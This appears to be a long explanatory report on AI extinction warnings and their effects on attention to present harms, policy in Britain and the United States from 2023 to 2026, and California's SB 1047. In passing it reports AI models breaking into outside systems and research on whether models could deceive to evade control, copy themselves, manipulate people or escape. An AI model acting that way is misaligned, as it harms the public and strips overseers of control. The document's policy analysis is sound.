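A larger problem is that rating scales don't require participants to choose between risks. A participant can give both extinction and misinformation a nine, while a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. The argument from finite attention is about choices of that kind. Hoes and Gilardi did take some measures that come closer to such choices. Across the first two studies, they asked people to rank outcomes, rate the importance of other social issues, support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, and say whether they supported various AI policies. The article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so its conclusion does not extend to what people would sign or support.

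Like most such experiments, these also measured only the immediate effect of a single reading, which might fade within a day or build up with repetition. By 2024 many people in the control group must already have heard about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more exposure. A distraction that happened in 2023 would have affected every group alike. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made a more careful claim than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

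At least one critic has publicly given up the distraction argument. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic of extinction warnings, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear of distraction had proved wrong both for individuals' opinions and for the fortunes of groups that lobby governments. He also thought the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

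*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the fears that 330 American participants described in their own words. Two years after the warnings, losing jobs was still by far the most common fear, mentioned 144 times. Misinformation came up 55 times, uncontrollable AI 49, bias 26 and privacy 17. Uncontrollable AI was thus mentioned nearly twice as often as bias, the harm that many of the original critics most wanted people to notice. Without a similar study from before 2023, nobody can say whether concern about bias had fallen or had always been low.

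The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals, but leaves open how it affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It discusses the finding alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Whittaker and Buolamwini were also worried mainly about institutions.

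### Policy, searches and grants in 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, whose analysis Swoboda and colleagues rely on, looked for institutional evidence of distraction. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the extinction camp than to its critics. He reasoned that if extinction warnings crowded out attention to present harms, the effect should show in policy, in what people searched for, and in the critics' followings and funding.

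Grunewald found little sign in policy that talk of extinction had distracted from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme risks, and Buolamwini herself called it comprehensive. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, electoral interference, privacy and workers' rights. Introducing a bill is easy, so these are better evidence of what lawmakers were paying attention to than of what they were prepared to do. Grunewald counted Britain's AI Safety Summit as some evidence of distraction, because three of its four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. He gave it less weight because an international meeting will naturally concentrate on global dangers.

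For search interest, he used Google data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model in which general interest in AI drives searches about both extinction and topics such as algorithmic bias. After holding general interest constant, he treated any remaining association between the two as the effect of extinction talk. He measured the effects in standard deviations, which describe how much a quantity normally varies. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from its median level of interest to about the 62nd percentile of its usual range.

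| Search topic | Estimated effect of one standard deviation more interest in extinction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

For most of the fourteen topics he tested, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Copyright showed the largest negative effect, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The small negative effect on "AI ethics" is perhaps harder to dismiss, because that is the name of the critics' own field. However, searches for it were well above their level before the warnings.

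Grunewald called this weak evidence and said the model was wrong. It assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. If a televised debate between Bender and someone who feared extinction led viewers to look up both, the model would attribute the extra searches for Bender to the talk of extinction. He also tested the model on prominent safety advocates, who should gain from interest in extinction. The results were mostly sensible, but they implied that this interest slightly reduced searches for the researcher Paul Christiano.

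The critics' Twitter followings grew at least as fast during and after spring 2023 as before, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan around that time. The warnings may well have made the critics more famous, because journalists covering the warnings needed someone to dispute them. But fame for rebutting extinction claims is not quite the same as attention to biased software.

Funding for work on present harms is stronger evidence against the claim of distraction. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount rose from about $114,000 to $443,000. A new Ford grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, was worth about $550,000 a year, compared with $333,000 under the previous one. In November ten American philanthropies promised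 more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, as Grunewald pointed out, so these grants might not yet reflect a change in their priorities.

All of this evidence is limited because ChatGPT had made everything connected with AI more prominent. The critics' funding and audiences could have grown, but by less than they would have without the warnings. The figures rule out a collapse in attention to present harms in 2023, but not a smaller loss hidden by the general rise in interest in AI.

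Swoboda and colleagues face the same difficulty, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They break the distraction argument into separate effects and ask of each whether it happened, whether extinction talk caused it and whether it would harm work on present problems. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains that better than warnings do. They point out that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. These alternative explanations are reasonable, but Swoboda and colleagues do little to test them against the critics' explanation. They also concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent loss of control.

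### News, hearings and budgets since then

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the AI model GPT-4o to sort English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI, 50.6% covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%, too few for extinction to have displaced most coverage of present harms. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.9%, so campaigners on data centres' water use had more reason to feel crowded out than campaigners on job losses. The published percentages cover the whole period together, so they don't show whether coverage changed after the spring of 2023.

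American state legislators seem to have been even less preoccupied with extinction risk. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks discussed in reports by state AI committees with those in research on how people interact with computers. AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones appeared in none of the committee reports but in 48% of the research. Over-reliance on AI in making decisions appeared in 27% of the reports and 32% of the research. The paper calls such counts a rough proxy for attention.

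According to Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, present harms were pushed aside in the US Senate, but mainly by things other than talk of extinction. She analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The recurring themes were AI's enormous promised benefits, the inevitability of its development, and the need for America to stay ahead and do things its own way. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said a pause wasn't going to happen, even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

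Russell's figure suggests how part of *Nature*'s argument might still be right. Warnings of extinction and promises of limitless wealth both present AI as immensely powerful, and senators who accept that view may find today's biased software trivial by comparison. Leach's study can neither confirm nor exclude this, because she identified themes but did not measure what caused them. An MIT project described in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) may allow a better test. It has scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents on how thoroughly they cover 24 kinds of risk. Sorting the scores by date would show whether coverage of discrimination or fraud fell as coverage of loss of control rose.

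Richards and colleagues had also worried about researchers' limited time. But *From paperclips to bombs* finds that discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed superintelligence for years, shifted towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT appeared, and that most contributors wrote about the whole range of risks. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of AI researchers in which respondents frequently worried about misuse, and their answers differed greatly from the extinction headlines.

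There is less evidence on whether concern about extinction diverts money from present harms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) complains that longtermism and effective altruism, two movements that have supported much of the work on extinction risk, receive "outsized resources". That may be true, but funding one cause takes money from another only if the money would otherwise have gone there. Some donors fund work on AI because they fear extinction, and without that fear they might have given to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets.

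AlgorithmWatch also makes a political version of the argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the CAIS statement's warning in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Within months, according to AlgorithmWatch, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits the claim that fear of extinction helped companies avoid regulation, but it fits equally well if von der Leyen wanted to help European business and would have done the same without the warning.

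### Whether the attention was misplaced

Even if extinction warnings did draw some attention from present harms, that would be a fault only if extinction deserved less attention than it got. The philosopher Huw Price attacked *Nature*'s editorial on this ground in July 2023, in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), and later at greater length in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people are entitled to ignore it. Dismissing a real extinction risk would do far more harm than investigating a false one, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to stop talking about it. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet that burden, especially with leading AI scientists on the other side.

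Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, closer to that of commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. The limit is crude because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and learn from each accident, and because nobody knows what would count as a single flight in AI development.

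Price also sees no reason to choose between the two kinds of risk, since regulators will have to deal with both. Brauner and Chan similarly argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*Time*, August 2023) that work on AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues agree that the work overlaps, but conclude that people can therefore concentrate on present harms without bringing up extinction.

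The main disagreement is over how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and think that fear of it repeats the mistake in Pascal's wager. Price accepts that tiny probabilities can lead to absurd conclusions, but replies that experts' estimates for AI are very far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Grunewald came to think that arguing about distraction was itself distracting people from this disagreement. People who put the risk at one in twenty will disagree with those who put it at one in ten million about how much attention it deserves, even if they agree on how much attention it has taken from other problems.

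## Britain and Washington take up the warnings, then retreat, 2023 to 2025

Governments had to act before experts agreed on how likely extinction was, and Britain's changed course fastest. On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, the British government published a white paper promising a "pro-innovation" approach to AI. Ministers left regulation to existing bodies and mentioned existential risk only briefly, as grave but improbable. When the CAIS statement came out two months later, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still called the government "keenly light touch". By early November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had quoted the statement in a speech, hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded a state institute to test frontier models.

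### How Britain came to AI safety

| Date in 2023 | Warning | British step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Pause letter | |
| 29 March | | White paper |
| 24 April | | £100m for a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| Early May | Hinton leaves Google | |
| 24 May | | Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May | CAIS statement | |
| 7 June | | Sunak announces a summit |
| 26 October | | Sunak quotes the CAIS statement and announces an institute |

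The taskforce already had its £100m when the CAIS statement appeared, so the statement cannot have first prompted the government to act. But ministers had set up the taskforce largely to develop British AI. It turned towards safety after Ian Hogarth became its chair in June. Hogarth, a technology investor, had written a widely read article in April about a race to "God-like AI", and he cited the CAIS statement when he appealed for researchers to join him.

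Sunak had also discussed extreme risks with AI companies before the statement appeared. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint account in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety did not publish the statement until six days later. Either Sunak had seen it early, or the two people who described the meeting had confused it with a later conversation. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled the three men telling him that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them, with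 profound implications for jobs and national security. He may therefore have responded first to what they told him privately, before they signed the public statement.

The companies agreed at that meeting to let British officials test their models before release, which no other government had secured. But nobody had settled what this meant in practice. TIME reports that the government then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials decided they needed the companies' goodwill more than the weights, and tested through a chat interface instead. As a compromise over secrecy, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests, so their staff could not see what the government was looking for, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information.

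### The Bletchley Park summit

Sunak explained his position most fully a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He quoted the CAIS statement in full and said that when so many of the biggest AI developers warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. He also told people not to lose sleep over extinction, and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He announced the AI Safety Institute but no legislation, saying that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

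The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, delegates discussed four kinds of risk: misuse of frontier models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, loss of control, and AI's integration into society, which covered bias, crime and elections. A week later, the prime minister's representative, Matt Clifford, told MPs that unacceptable bias counted as a safety risk and that he rejected the division between short-term and long-term dangers (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

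All 28 countries present, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Sunak had pressed them to say that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). The countries also listed concerns such as bias and privacy, but did not mention extinction. They commissioned a scientific report on AI risks from Yoshua Bengio, who published it with 95 other experts in January 2025.

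A smaller group of Western governments and their allies agreed with nine AI companies on testing the next generation of models before release. China took no part. Clifford told the committee that this was always the plan, because Chinese companies did not serve Western customers and the tests would involve national security. He thought the summit's greatest achievement was putting AI safety on the international agenda. He said that in the summer his team would probably have been happy with that alone.

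### How much the warnings moved Sunak

Sunak quoted a warning and said he was acting because of it, which is unusually direct evidence that it influenced him. Sanchez Graells (2023) also wrote, in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, that claims about extinction seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, credited the pause letter. He says in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) that everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel" before it.

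Clifford's account is less dramatic and suggests that the government was persuaded mainly by the technology itself. He told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, that companies would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, and that not even their makers could predict what those models would do. He said this was "not a doom and gloom story". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he attributed much of what happened in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was limited time to act and that Britain was nimble enough to do so.

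Sunak had other motives too. Britain's technology envoy to Washington, Joe White, told ITPro Today that the prime minister had chosen existential risk partly to avoid duplicating the G7's work. Critics in the same article suspected that Sunak, who was unpopular and had a weak economy, wanted to attract technology companies. These motives are compatible with real concern and help explain why Britain acted when other governments that heard the same warnings did not. Sunak took his subject and some of his urgency from the warnings, but they would probably have led to much less under a prime minister who was not looking for a role in AI.

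They also met resistance at home. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* called for a change of emphasis. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, the committee thought the government had taken too narrow a view of safety and risked missing an "AI goldrush". The peers thought fears for human existence were exaggerated, and were almost certain that no such danger would materialise within three years.

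This was partly a reaction against the warnings, but the peers were not hostile to AI safety. Decision Marketing's *Govt’s AI apocalypse fears ‘put UK tech goldrush at risk’* reports that they accepted nobody could rule out catastrophe and wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. That was more than Sunak had offered. They also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's summary, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

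### Washington in 2023

American senators took longer to understand the warnings about extinction. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

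In July, after the CAIS statement, the same subcommittee heard from Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei warned that AI might help people make biological weapons within a few years. In September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models. The Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums on AI that autumn, including one on "doomsday scenarios" and others on jobs, elections and copyright. Extinction had become a subject senators could discuss, but Congress passed neither the licensing proposal nor any other broad AI law. When Schumer's group published its conclusions in May 2024, its most prominent request was at least $32 billion a year for AI research.

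The White House moved sooner by relying on promises, with no fines for companies that broke them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to let outsiders test their models before release, protect model weights from theft, label AI-generated content and study bias and privacy. Eight more joined in September.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had legal force. Its provisions on dangerous capabilities required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used. These companies also had to explain how they protected the model's weights and report the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. Other provisions tightened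 checks on orders for synthetic DNA and, according to ITPro Today, required agencies funding life-science projects to guard against engineered biological materials.

The order never mentioned extinction. It came closest in its definition of the models that worried the government, which included those able to evade human control through deception, along with those that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

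Much of the rest dealt with present harms. Biden told agencies to prevent discrimination by algorithms used in housing, welfare and criminal justice, to protect patients and consumers, to study job losses, to strengthen privacy and to develop ways to label AI-generated content. Many of these ideas came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which predated the warnings. The warnings are more likely to have inspired the reporting rules, which resemble the pause letter's demand for government tracking. But no American official credited the warnings as explicitly as Sunak had in Britain. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told reporters that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had also added to the president's worries.

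Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute in a speech in London as the Bletchley summit opened. She argued that AI already posed threats that were existential to the people concerned, such as a patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Washington had accepted the case for testing frontier models but avoided Sunak's way of talking about them.

### The OpenAI board and effective altruism

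Two weeks after the summit, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on extinction risk. Many commentators therefore described the affair as an attempt by frightened people to halt AI.

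The evidence for that is poor. Altman had signed the CAIS statement, and so had Ilya Sutskever, another of the directors who voted him out. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the company's safety procedures, so safety was not entirely irrelevant. But the dismissal was neither a response to the public warnings nor a backlash against them.

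Its aftermath did hurt the people associated with them. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and said it could have delayed AI's benefits to the world. Trust in the movement had already suffered for reasons unrelated to AI. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud on the second day of the Bletchley summit.

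Meanwhile, reporters in Britain found that donors linked to effective altruism had funded three of the four organisations that became partners of Sunak's taskforce in September 2023, including the Center for AI Safety. The government disputed that the movement had shaped its policy. In Washington, reporters found that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described a "small army" of believers dominating the capital's thinking on AI, and quoted the view that the movement had become a doomsday cult.

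The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* took a similar line in March 2024. It discussed a report funded by the State Department that compared AI with nuclear weapons. It also covered a reported staff revolt at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), home of the new American institute. Staff were said to object to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on extinction risk, but the government appointed him anyway.

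These reports were partly a reaction to the warnings. Foundations often pay for experts to work in Congress, and this case was newsworthy because the funders believed in AI doom. Some of the criticism would have been fair whatever cause the funders supported, because voters have an interest in knowing who pays the people advising their representatives. The criticism lowered trust in the people giving the warnings, but at first it did little to stop them from gaining influence.

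### The reversal of early 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. Three days later he ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and called for systems free of "ideological bias".

France held the next large summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February and called it the AI Action Summit, leaving out the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He attacked European regulation, warned against dealing with authoritarian governments and said that when a dominant company requested safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. About 60 countries signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British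 government complained that the statement offered too little on national security.

Days later, Labour ministers renamed Britain's institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth, still its chair, insisted it had concentrated on security from the start. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had asked it to study social harms, and that it had invited grant applications on them. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed his country's institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

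### What survived

Both institutes still test frontier models, though they have fared very differently. In 2026 the Trump administration renamed the American one again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name includes the idea behind the extinction warnings, but "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026).

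| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | £66m a year (AI Security Institute) | $10m a year (Associated Press) |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (AI Security Institute) | Less than a third of the British number |
| Leadership in late 2026 | A permanent director | An acting director |
| Testing before release | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Yes, by voluntary agreement |
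| Power to block a model | None | None |
| Reports on individual models | Publishes some | Stopped in June 2026 |

The staff comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also puts British funding at almost six times the American level. The Associated Press puts it at about eight times. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £66m is about $88m, or nearly nine times the American level. By all three estimates, the United States, which builds most of the leading models, spends far less than Britain on checking them.

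In October 2026 British ministers also promised the AI Security Institute a further £120m. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the pledge to recent incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems. The institute's director is now Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI and led the work on both the institute and the summit, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*. Despite its new name, the institute still studies loss of control, including whether models could copy themselves, manipulate people or escape attempts to control them.

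The institute still cannot declare a model safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every danger. The institute can find problems, and companies often fix them, but The New York Times notes that it has no regulatory power and gets no information about how companies train their best models.

The American institute works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), and in July 2026 Christiano was still its head of AI safety. But Transformer describes it as sidelined. In April 2026 the White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October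 the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that politicians will influence the institute's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. A bipartisan bill would double its budget to $20m, but the bill's sponsor says it needs about $100m, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

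### Whether it was a backlash

Both governments broadly kept their work on extreme risks and cut work on present harms. Britain's institute stopped working on bias but continued its work on biological weapons and loss of control. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for the American institute to test frontier models for national security risks, and for NIST to delete references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on managing AI risk. This suggests that extinction warnings were not the main target, since politicians reacting mainly against them should have cut the work on extreme risks first. The evidence is imperfect, because Republicans had separate reasons to dislike work on bias.

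A change of party in the White House better explains the American repeal. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to revoke Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump then revoked it along with 77 other presidential orders and memoranda, most of which had no connection with AI. He would very likely have revoked it even if nobody had warned of extinction.

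The change of governing party cannot explain Britain's retreat, because Labour had promised more regulation than the outgoing government. It won the July 2024 election on a pledge of binding rules for the companies making the most powerful models, but no bill had reached Parliament by the following January, when ministers published a plan to use AI for economic growth. Shearer and Davies (2025), in *Code Dependency*, describe Labour's early language on AI as both "bullish and deferential". The government changed the institute's name within days of Vance's speech. Britain needed investment from American companies and good relations with Washington, and those pressures would explain the retreat without any backlash among British voters, who remained worried about AI.

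Competition with China had a more limited role. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones on the day Trump revoked the order, too late to have influenced a promise made six months earlier. The release probably did sharpen Vance's speech. But American politicians had already worried about China throughout 2023, when they were holding hearings on catastrophic risk and Britain was inviting Chinese ministers to Bletchley.

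Commercial interest fits the timing of the retreat in both countries. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* observes that Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision in fifteen months. By then, legislators were proposing specific duties and his company had much more to lose, but as far as anyone knows he still believed that AI was dangerous. Investors who had never accepted the warnings, such as Marc Andreessen, opposed Biden's order and backed Trump in 2024.

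Officials' remarks show the backlash most clearly. Vance's remark about companies that ask for safety rules was aimed at signatories of the CAIS statement who had then requested regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, and by November he was attacking a "doomer industrial complex" funded by effective altruists. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of AI's risks. Sacks was reacting to extinction warnings, but he made these remarks after the government had reversed its policy.

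The warnings may also have provoked commercial resistance indirectly, if they helped persuade Biden to make companies report on their largest models and those rules helped turn investors against him. Nobody has measured how much of the resistance arose this way, and investors had other complaints about Biden, including his policies on cryptocurrency, taxes and mergers.

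## California's SB 1047 and the industry campaign against safety laws

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) on 7 February 2024, giving AI companies a specific bill to oppose. One of its three official sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, so the organisation behind the CAIS statement was now asking for a binding law. Companies whose leaders had signed the statement had to decide whether to support it.

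### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost of more than $100m. It also covered a new version of such a model if the further training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10m. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the calculation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, so a model trained from scratch for $20m would have stayed outside the law however capable it was.

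The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500m of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The clause about models acting with little oversight came closest to addressing loss of control. The bill's opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction and the need for "human controls", but not extinction.

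SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan setting out how they would test for critical harm and when they would shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the danger and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Developers would also have had to publish a redacted version of the plan, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report dangerous incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

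If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $500m, the maximum penalty would have been $50m for a first violation and $150m for a later one, excluding any damages.

### How people argued about it

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it for the lower house in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies who feared a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Committee staff quoted the pause letter at length and the CAIS statement in full, listed the best-known signatories, and called the bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger.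 The warnings had evidently reached California's legislators and given them arguments for a law, although the staff may have been looking for authorities to cite for a bill they already liked.

Wiener and the sponsors were more reserved. When the bill passed, his office's press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, described it as protection against cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime, and as a "light touch" measure that wrote the companies' voluntary promises into law. In the same release, Geoffrey Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" but did not say what he thought AI might do to humanity. Nate Soares of MIRI later argued that the bill's supporters should have spoken openly about extinction.

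Opponents still raised existential risk even though the bill did not use the word "extinction". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained that the bill dealt with hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few delusional think tanks. Opponents could easily connect the bill to extinction risk because the Center for AI Safety's purpose was well known.

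The business lobby hardly mentioned extinction. According to the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague duties, harsh penalties and liability for harm that others might do with a company's model. It said the state should regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. It also found a flaw in an early draft, which let developers claim an exemption for harmless models, but only before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption, though that meant every covered developer had to follow the rules.

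Wiener made larger concessions in August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" as the earlier draft had required. Reasonable care is a familiar standard in American law. False statements about compliance would no longer count as perjury. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main duties to an existing agency. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it.

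These changes won over some companies, but opposition still grew. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August. The next day the Senate accepted the amendments by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Only one senator had voted against the earlier, stronger version. By the time of the second vote, senators had heard much more from the industry and from leading Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

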